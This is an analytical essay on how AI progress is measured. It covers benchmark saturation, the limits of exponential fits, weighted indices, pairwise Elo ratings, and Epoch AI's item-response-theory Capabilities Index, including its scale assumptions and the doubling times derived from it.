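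Leaked answers probably don't explain the earlier gains. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those problems and 50% of the ones OpenAI had never seen, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

The record on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions, has been almost flat for five months at a level far below 100%. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the best score in OpenAI's September table is 0.3 points higher. Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath, scores 57.2%. It is unclear whether the remaining questions are very hard or have wrong answers in the answer key.

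Akhtar and colleagues have a separate word for such plateaus. In their terms, a benchmark has stagnated if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable but not near the highest attainable score. Their saturation index does not capture this distinction, because it measures only how tightly the leaders cluster:

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high. Some of these may be tests on which all the leading models do equally badly.

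The count also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. For the five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table, this gives S = 0.93, or "very high" saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.34, or "moderate". When they switched to the ordinary standard error for all their benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore less reliable than the finding that some are much more saturated than others.

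The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and this trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with secret test questions didn't seem to be less saturated, but only four of the 60 had them. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions.

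### Why an exponential cannot follow a percentage for long

An exponential fitted to test scores must eventually fail, because it will predict scores above 100%. If it starts at s%, it reaches 100% after log₂(100/s) doubling times, which is one doubling time from 50% and fewer than seven from 1%.

In spring 2026, *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examined four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, had fitted exponentials to benchmark scores. On the GPQA Diamond chart, the fitted curve reached 100% at the end of 2025, and Mollick made it flat from there. The curve also lay above the scores of the latest eight models. According to the paper, a straight line would fit better, and a logistic curve better still.

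An exponential did fit the chart for GDPval, which measures how often AI beats human experts at professional tasks, but the chart had only five points and the score was already near its maximum. It had reached 87% on March 5, and with the fitted doubling time of 237 days it would pass 100% around April 21, so the exponential could not continue beyond then.

The critique is right about the curves, but it should not treat the charts as evidence that AI improvement is slowing, because the scores would level off near the maximum even if improvement were not slowing. The GPQA Diamond chart rules out exponential growth in the score but does not show how fast capability is growing.

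An analyst can avoid the ceiling by plotting the odds, s/(1 − s), instead of the score s, because the odds have no maximum. If capability rises linearly and the logistic formula holds, the odds grow exponentially. Claude models' GPQA Diamond scores rose from 31.9% to 91.3% in 27 months, so the odds doubled every 6.0 months on average. Guessing alone would score 25%, and correcting for that floor shortens the estimated doubling time to 4.3 months.

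### What replacing solved tests does to the trend

Because designers fill a replacement benchmark with tasks that current models fail, the newest tests tend to show rapid progress just as the old ones show almost none. The three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, are an extreme example. These scores come from OpenAI's table:

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
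|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 2.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 |

The two models score nearly the same on the first two versions of ARC-AGI but far apart on the third. Part of that gap may be because OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two changed settings.

Choosing questions because models fail them can also make scores jump when there was no progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each candidate question correctly, and the designers keep only the questions it got wrong. Its recorded score on the new test is 0%. A second model of the same ability, which played no part in the selection, would score about 50%. The first model would also score about 50% if it were run again, but a chart that uses its original answers would show a gain of about 50 percentage points between the two models.

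The same selection can cause a stall later, because it concentrates faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and a model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. It is marked wrong on 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. In a benchmark made from these 240 questions, 21% have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the original pool, and scores will level off near 79% however good the models become.

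A replacement benchmark sometimes also removes an advantage that came from old material. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, but 39% on a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities from the preceding three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the newer version. These scores don't show whether the models had seen the older vulnerabilities in training or the new ones are harder to exploit.

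Replacing a benchmark can also change which ability is tested. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform AI. Epoch's own FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September 2026, gives up the last of these, since it consists of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August. A trend that runs from school word problems to open research questions therefore does not measure one fixed skill.

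### How well the remedies work

The difficulty of a new, harder test is very uncertain at first. Suppose the best model scores 2%. If the slope is 1, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above that model's capability, and at 0.55 units a year the frontier would need seven years to reach 50%. If the slope is 4, the gap is just under one unit and the frontier would need less than two years. One low score fits both cases equally well. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks because most of the available scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve.

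Adding questions makes any test more precise, but the number needed for a given precision rises steeply as scores approach 100%. On a 198-question test with a slope of 1, sampling error alone makes the estimate of a model's capability uncertain by about 0.14 units at a score of 50% and 0.36 units at 96%. Getting the same precision at 96% as at 50% would take 6.5 times as many questions.

Researchers can extend a trend from one benchmark to the next if some models have informative scores on both, but often none do. In data Epoch AI published in 2025, five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Connecting two such benchmarks requires others of intermediate difficulty.

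A measure without a maximum score can't flatten because scores are approaching 100%, but it can still run out of tasks that are hard enough, as METR's did for time horizons above 16 hours. Ratings from pairwise votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, also have no upper limit, but if the tasks are so easy that both answers are perfect, voters can only guess which is better.

Analysts can also drop scores near 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues did this in their simulations, keeping only scores between 5% and 95%. This removes the least informative results but introduces a bias. A model whose true score is 95% stays in the data only if chance lowers its measured score, and one whose true score is 5% stays only if chance raises it. Strong models then look weaker than they are and weak models look stronger, which makes the trend too flat. Analysts can avoid this by keeping all the scores and giving the extreme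 ones less weight, as long as they set the floor and ceiling correctly.

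## Combining scores into one index

The simplest way to turn a model's scores into one number is a weighted average, which multiplies each score by its benchmark's weight and adds up the results. Artificial Analysis does this for its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1 of November 2026, with a quarter of the weight in each of four categories.

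| Category | Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Multi-week business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks done through a command line | 10% |
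| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows done through a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding hallucination (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

An average can be split into the contribution of each component. In September 2026, under version 4.3 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The component scores in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) show that about two thirds of that gap came from two components. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had a weight of 10%, Astra scored 59% and Sol scored 40%, which added 1.9 points to the gap. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and this added another two points even though the measure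 had a weight of only 5%. A reader who doesn't care about hallucination can subtract those two points.

Whoever builds an index has to choose how much weight each score gets, and no set of weights is the correct one. Artificial Analysis gave agent tasks 25% of the total in January 2026, 34% in June and 30% in September. Each change helps or hurts developers whose models are good at agent work, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

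### A changed test list breaks the series

Artificial Analysis has to replace the tests in its index as they saturate. In January 2026 it removed three that the leading models had mastered, including MMLU-Pro, and added three harder ones. VentureBeat reported that the top models had scored 73 on the old version of the index and 50 or below on the new one. The firm dropped IFBench in June because it had saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. By November, none of the ten tests in January's version remained in its original form.

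Some models have published scores under more than one version. The figures below come from the firm's announcements in June, August and September, and from Artificial Analysis' page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1, June) | 50 (version 4.3, September) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1, August) | 51 (version 4.3, September) |
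| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (version 4.3, September) | 57 (version 5.0.1, November) |

September's joint leaders, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, beat August's leader by two points on the same tests, yet the highest published score fell from 63 in August to 53 in September. Plotting the highest published score each month would therefore make AI appear to have got worse.

Changing the list of tests can also change the distance between two models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces Artificial Analysis' first assessment, that Astra performed similarly to Sol on the index. On September 4 the firm changed the list, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra four points ahead. A few days later it replaced two more tests and the lead grew to six points, of which the two new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, account for 2.4. With these changes, the step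 from Sol to Astra went from looking like no progress to looking like a substantial gain.

The best remedy is to run the old models on the new tests. Artificial Analysis does this for many models, but it takes time and money, and companies withdraw old models from sale. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, keeps an online gallery of language models. On November 2, he found that only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page on Artificial Analysis's site had a score under version 5.0. He stores scores from the two versions separately because a difference between them may reflect the tests as well as the models.

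An analyst could also splice the versions together, using models with scores on both. Claude Fable 5 scored 10 points lower on September's version than on June's, while Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points lower on September's than on August's. These estimates of the shift differ by two points, which is as large as the September leaders' advantage over Opus 5. A small update in August may explain part of the difference, but a splice would be uncertain even without it, because harder tests don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

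Scores can change even when the list of tests stays the same. In its August update, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade three of the tests and adopted a corrected version of a fourth. Most models' totals moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The firm had earlier estimated the index's margin of error at less than one point either way. It based that estimate on repeated runs of the same tests, so the estimate covers random variation between runs but not changes in the grading.

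### Ratings from pairwise votes

Pairwise ratings don't use percentages at all. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, sees two models' answers to the same task and picks the better one. A formula then converts the record of wins and losses into ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model rated R₁ should beat a model rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

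GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that was part of the Intelligence Index until October 2026, works this way. In January, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1442, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1403 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1259. By the formula, GPT-5.2 should win 56% of its comparisons with Opus and 74% of those with Sonnet.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change the result. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix one rating by convention. In June it set human experts at 1000 on GDPval-AA, but in September it instead set the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a rating of 1500 did not mean the same thing in both months.

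A model's rating also depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose X wins 64% of its votes against Y, which puts X 100 points ahead. A third model, Z, then joins and wins exactly half its votes against each of them. No set of ratings fits all three results, because Z's results imply that X and Y are equal. If every pair has the same number of votes, the best compromise puts X about 67 points ahead of Y, so X loses a third of its lead even though no vote between X and Y has changed.

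Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index, to keep index totals stable. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the model's total. The drawback is that ratings frozen in different months are based on comparisons with different sets of models.

### Estimating capability and difficulty together

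Schools have a similar problem when they want to compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of results. The ECI applies the idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function. The formula resembles the one for Elo ratings, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a rival's rating.

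The method can place a model on the scale even if the model was tested on only some of the benchmarks. In a small example, there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | not tested | 88% |

Solving the formula for the gap between capability and difficulty gives ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. The gap is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%.

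1. The scale needs a starting point, so let the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0. Model A scores 50% on it and has a capability of 0. Model B scores 88% and has a capability of 2.
2. On the hard benchmark A scores 12%, so the difficulty must be 2 units above A's capability, which makes it 2. B's score of 50% gives the same answer.
3. Model C scores 88% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. This places C at 4.

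C never took the easy benchmark, but the method still compares it with A and predicts that C would score 98% on that benchmark. The comparison depends on A and B having taken both benchmarks, because their scores show how much harder one is than the other.

Simple averages of the available scores are 31% for A, 69% for B and 88% for C. The order is right, but the two equal steps in capability become steps of 38 and 19 points, so progress seems to slow down. The order can also be wrong: a model tested only on the easy benchmark, with a score of 88%, would tie with C, although its capability is only 2.

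Epoch AI's data contain real links of this kind. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be much harder. The smaller GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, scored 8% on FrontierMath. From these two FrontierMath scores alone, the formula gives the benchmark a slope of about 0.31 and a difficulty of about 147. Epoch's estimates will differ because it uses every model's scores at once.

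### Fitting the scale to real data

With real data, no set of numbers reproduces every score exactly. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method for the ECI, had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. From these scores they estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

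A computer fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes using least squares. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicted all the scores, and measured how far each prediction was from the real score. It then adjusted the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. This took a few seconds. The typical error after fitting was about 10 percentage points, so the index describes the general pattern of scores well but is a rough guide to any single score.

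The method calculates capability scores without using models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them, so if the scores rise steadily over time, that is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

Ho and colleagues still had to choose an origin and a unit for the scale arbitrarily, because many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so all the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty also changes no predictions if all the slopes are halved. The researchers fixed the origin and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60.

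The ECI instead anchors its scale to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Setting A at 130 and B at 150 in the example above moves C to 170, gives the benchmarks difficulties of 130 and 150, and reduces the slopes from 1 to 0.1. Every predicted score stays the same.

Unlike a weighted average, a scale of this kind can stay much the same when the set of benchmarks changes. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median estimate of the frontier's yearly gain was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing which benchmark fixed the origin and unit also made little difference.

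### What the slope does

WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale (145.4) but very different slopes, as these figures from Epoch AI show.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
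| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark measures capability more precisely than a shallow one for models near its difficulty. In that range, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 2 on WeirdML. If a model's score is 5 percentage points too high through luck, an ECI estimate based on ARC-AGI alone would be about 1 point too high, and one based on WeirdML alone would be about 2.5 points too high.

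Further up the scale, WeirdML distinguishes between models better than ARC-AGI does. At an ECI of 165, a model should score 98% on ARC-AGI, where another ECI point adds only 0.3 percentage points. It should score 83% on WeirdML, where another ECI point still adds 1.1 percentage points. An index that covers many years therefore benefits from both kinds of benchmark.

The slopes also determine how much each benchmark influences a model's rating. For a model near 145, ARC-AGI counts for more than WeirdML because a small change in capability changes the ARC-AGI score more. For a model at 165, the balance shifts towards WeirdML. Epoch doesn't assign each benchmark a fixed weight, whereas the Intelligence Index does.

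### The current version of the ECI

Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving one model's capability until the total error rose by 5%. These bars show which estimates are imprecise, but not how probable a given value is. The current ECI uses the same formula but fits it with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values and their probabilities.

The calculation needs a rule for how probable any real score is, given the expected one. Epoch uses the beta distribution, a family of curves that cover only the range from 0 to 1, so the rule never allows for a score of 110%. The standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is

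2 × σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the amount of noise in benchmark b when the expected score is 50%. With σ_b at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. Least squares treats an error of 5 points as equally serious everywhere. Under the beta distribution, 5 points is an ordinary deviation for a model that should score 50% and a surprising one for a model that should score 98%. Epoch estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks count for less. Because the beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, Epoch changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%.

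Bayesian methods also require a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. For capability and difficulty, Epoch treats every value in a very wide range as equally plausible. The estimates therefore depend almost entirely on the data, and a model doesn't score higher just for being new, expensive or made by a famous company.

A computer then draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, drawing sets more often the better they explain the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the true value has a 90% probability of lying inside if the statistical model is right. The interval doesn't account for the formula being wrong, for example because one number can't describe models with different strengths.

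Epoch rescales each draw to put the two anchor models at exactly 130 and 150, so the anchors have no uncertainty, and the uncertainty about the distance between them passes to all the other models. Suppose that in one draw the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have raw scores of 1.0 and 1.8, and a newer model has 2.6. The newer model's ECI is then 170. If GPT-5 has 1.9 in another draw and the other scores are the same, the newer model's ECI is 165.6. The further a model lies above GPT-5, the more a small error in the distance between the anchors affects it. Such an error moves all the newest models in the same direction, so the order of two recent models can be more certain than it appears from their separate intervals.

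A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Once it qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those outside that range. Without the range requirement, a strong model could qualify with four scores of 99%, which would show only that its capability is high. But the requirement can also exclude strong models until there are enough hard tests. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, Tier 4 of FrontierMath and all three versions of ARC-AGI, so none of those results would count towards its four.

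### Thin links between old and new models

In the example with models A, B and C, two models linked the benchmarks by taking both, and each link gave the same answer. If only A had taken both, and the hard benchmark's slope were unknown, the scores would not have determined C's capability. With a slope of 1, C's capability is 4, as before. With a slope of 2, A's score of 12% puts the benchmark's difficulty at 1, and C's score of 88% puts C's capability at 2. With a slope of 0.5, the difficulty is 4 and C's capability is 8. All three slopes fit the scores perfectly. The scores alone can determine how far apart the old and new models are only if at least two models of different capability link the pair of benchmarks.

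Even when the slope is known, a single link is weak. If the hard benchmark has 50 questions, a score of 12% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A score one standard error lower would put C at 4.5, and a score one standard error higher would put it at 3.6. The same error would affect every model connected to A only through the hard benchmark. The distances between those models would still be correct, but the chart would show a false jump or pause between the old models and the new ones.

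Links are scarce because testers have little reason to run a new model on a test it will pass easily, or an old one on a test it will fail. Ho and colleagues had results for only a handful of models from before 2023, and left them out of their main analysis. When they added these models' roughly 100 scores, the frontier's estimated gain fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in those years, or the weak links may have misplaced the old models on the index. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

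The longer series also put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, but many users found the second step less impressive. The researchers suggest that this mismatch arose because there were many more releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual, and because the estimates for the earliest models are especially unreliable.

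A shortage of shared results also limits comparisons between organisations. Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, the AECI, mostly on benchmarks that nobody else uses. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI scores because too few results connect the two datasets.

Requiring more scores per model strengthens the links but removes models from the chart. When Ho and colleagues varied this requirement, the overall results stayed similar, though a looser requirement included more models with implausibly high or low capability estimates.

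### Counting the same evidence twice

The method uses each benchmark's average score rather than the results on individual questions, because testers often publish only the average. Splitting a benchmark in two therefore doubles its weight. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 2 and its score on another implies 3. If the two benchmarks are equally steep and equally noisy, the best estimate is about 2.5. If the first benchmark had been published as two halves, the method would combine 2, 2 and 3 into an estimate of about 2.3.

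Splitting would also make the result look more certain. The calculation treats the halves as separate evidence, so the interval would shrink by about 18% even though the model had answered no additional questions. Two benchmarks with different names that test nearly the same skill also make the result look more certain than it should.

A weighted average with weights fixed by hand doesn't have this problem. If Artificial Analysis split Terminal-Bench 4.0 into two halves, it could give each half a weight of 5%, and the total would stay the same. Ho and colleagues suggest collecting results for individual questions and fitting the model to those, as educational testers do. They didn't do this themselves because many benchmarks lack such results, so they would have had to use far fewer tests.

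### New data revises old scores

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model can change another model's score. If later results showed that the hard benchmark in the example had a difficulty of 2.4, model C would move from 4 to 4.4 without anyone retesting it. Epoch warns that scores may shift slightly for this reason, and that it may later revisit the two anchors.

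When Ho and colleagues added scores from before 2023, GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61, o3 from 2.51 to 2.48 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62, although nobody had retested the three models. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by about 6%.

The newest models' scores are probably the least settled, because they depend on the newest benchmarks, whose difficulty Ho and colleagues probably overestimated. If later data lower a benchmark's estimated difficulty, the scores that relied on it fall too. An analyst who compares a score from a chart published in January with one from a chart published in June may therefore mistake a revision for progress, so both scores should come from the same fit.

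Epoch could stop old scores from moving by permanently fixing every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It does something close to this in its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which take the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general ECI and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using the older least-squares method. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the results can't show long-term trends in different fields. This is because the slopes come from the general ECI. If models improved at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else, their scores on mathematics benchmarks would rise quickly compared with their general capability. The general fit would therefore give those benchmarks steep slopes. A large rise in scores would then count as a modest rise in capability, and the mathematics index would climb at about the same pace as the general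 one.

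## What the units of an index allow one to say

GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, but the number alone doesn't show which calculations with it are valid. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed deciding this by sorting measurement scales according to how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean.

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists mineral hardness as an example and classifies raw test scores as ordinal too. Three minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 10 and 11.

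On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is set by convention. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios do change between the two scales, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it is not meaningful to call 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, 10°C and 20°C are 283 and 293, so the second is about 3.5% hotter.

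Saying that AI has improved requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that it improves steadily or faster than before requires an interval scale, and saying that its capability doubles every year requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A weaker exponential claim, that the gains double each time, doesn't need a true zero. In the series 5, 6, 8, 12, 20, the gains double although the scores don't, and adding a constant to every score would leave the gains unchanged.

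Statisticians have long argued about Stevens's categories. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who apply the categories ignore criticisms as old as the categories. But one can ask whether a statement remains true after a legitimate renumbering even if that argument is unsettled.

Percentage differences in capability depend on where a scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary. GPT-5's ECI of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. On the older scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 46% higher than that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% higher than that of the October version. None of these percentages describes the models. A ratio of two slopes is safer. If the line is 1.9 times as steep after some date as before it, it will be 1.9 times as steep on any scale that differs only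 in its zero and unit.

Some useful statements depend only on how the index orders the models. If one company reaches a rival's level seven months after the rival did, the lag is seven months under any rescaling of the index that preserves the order.

### One dataset, three shapes

Suppose a developer's best model has a capability of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four successive years, and each year's model takes the same benchmark, which has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 1. The odds in the last column are successes per failure.

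| Year | Capability | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 62% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 3 | 82% | 4.48 |

The three columns describe the same models giving the same answers, but each grows differently. Capability rises in a straight line. The score follows an S-curve: it gains 20, 24 and 20 points in successive years, and would gain only 11 and then 5 in the next two if capability kept rising at the same rate. The odds grow exponentially, multiplying by 2.72 every year and doubling every 8.3 months.

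The algebra is general. Let capability be C = a + bt. Under the logistic formula, the odds on a benchmark of difficulty D are

odds = e^(slope × (C − D)) = e^(slope × (a − D)) × e^(slope × b × t)

The odds grow exponentially in t, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (slope × b). Taking their logarithm gives a line again, and exponentiating them gives growth faster than any exponential. An analyst who is free to transform the scale can give a steadily rising series almost any rising shape. Calling the growth exponential therefore tells us nothing about AI unless there is a reason to prefer one unit to the others.

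The doubling time also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the odds of success should double every 7.4 months on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and every 2.8 months on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Each figure describes the odds of success on one benchmark, so neither is the doubling time of AI capability.

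### Whether the capability scale has real intervals

Calling the ECI trend linear assumes that a one-point gain at 110 represents as much progress as a one-point gain at 150. Educational testers have argued over the same assumption for decades, because item response theory is supposed to turn scores that only rank pupils into a scale with equal intervals.

This claim is strongest for the Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, easy or hard. *Promoting the Rasch Model* quotes Tennant and Conaghan, who wrote in 2007 that Rasch analysis yields an interval-level variable if the data fit the model.

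Ballou (2012), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, examined the use of scales said to have equal intervals to rate teachers by their pupils' gains. Equal intervals require ability and difficulty to form a conjoint additive structure, meaning roughly that the two combine by simple addition, and Ballou argues that this is hard to confirm. Even where the condition holds, Ballou warns, the scale may not capture what people mean by achievement. Switching to methods that use only the order of the scores changed the estimates for teachers.

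Simple addition implies that if question A is harder than question B for one test-taker, it must be harder for all of them. The benchmarks in the ECI break this rule because their lines have different slopes and therefore cross. A model with an ECI of 140 should do worse on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should do better on ARC-AGI.

The ECI instead assumes that the curve relating score to capability has the same shape for every benchmark, once shifted and stretched. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this. It would mean, for instance, that on any benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or software repair, going from 27% to 50% takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%. If the shape of the curve can differ between benchmarks, the scores determine only the order of the models.

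The shape of the curve matters more for scores near 0% or 100% than for those in the middle. In the example above, replacing the logistic curve with the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues also tried hardly affects the steps between 18% and 82%. But a later step from 92% to 97% is a full unit of capability with the logistic curve, while with the straight line it is about a fifth as large as the step from 38% to 62%. An index with many overlapping benchmarks can measure most models by their mid-range scores, so the choice of curve probably has little effect on the overall trend. However, Ho and colleagues compared only how well the two curves fit, and they give no yearly trend for the straight line.

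The essay's own check supports the same conclusion. Across models, the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with plain rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because ranks are a bad measure of progress. If a company released a hundred small updates instead of one large one, the line would rise much faster.

A harder problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose AI progress slows down, but designers build each new benchmark to separate models over a narrower range. Scores on every new test would still climb from 20% to 80% in a year. The fitting method can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks share the same curve shape. School testers face a similar difficulty when they link exams for different ages. According to the essay, some linking methods make older children appear to learn faster and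 others make them appear to slow down, with little evidence to decide between them.

Even a perfect Rasch scale would not settle the matter, because its unit would be the odds of answering benchmark questions. The essay compares this with football, where running speed has a real unit and faster players are usually better, but nobody thinks that doubling a player's speed doubles their ability. I would not go as far as the essay's title, because within the range where many benchmarks overlap, the ECI's intervals are a reasonable convention, and a large change in its slope would need an explanation.

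### From the linear trend to a time horizon

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give the unit some meaning, they suggest comparing it to familiar jumps between models. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so the frontier advances by about half that much each year.

Their other suggestion is to convert capability into METR's time horizon. They took the models that had both figures, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and kept the rest for checking. The result, in minutes, is

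time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit gives time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. Its R² is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Errors on individual models can still be large. If horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error is about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2.

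The constant −4.58 cancels out of any growth rate. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, and the doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1 months

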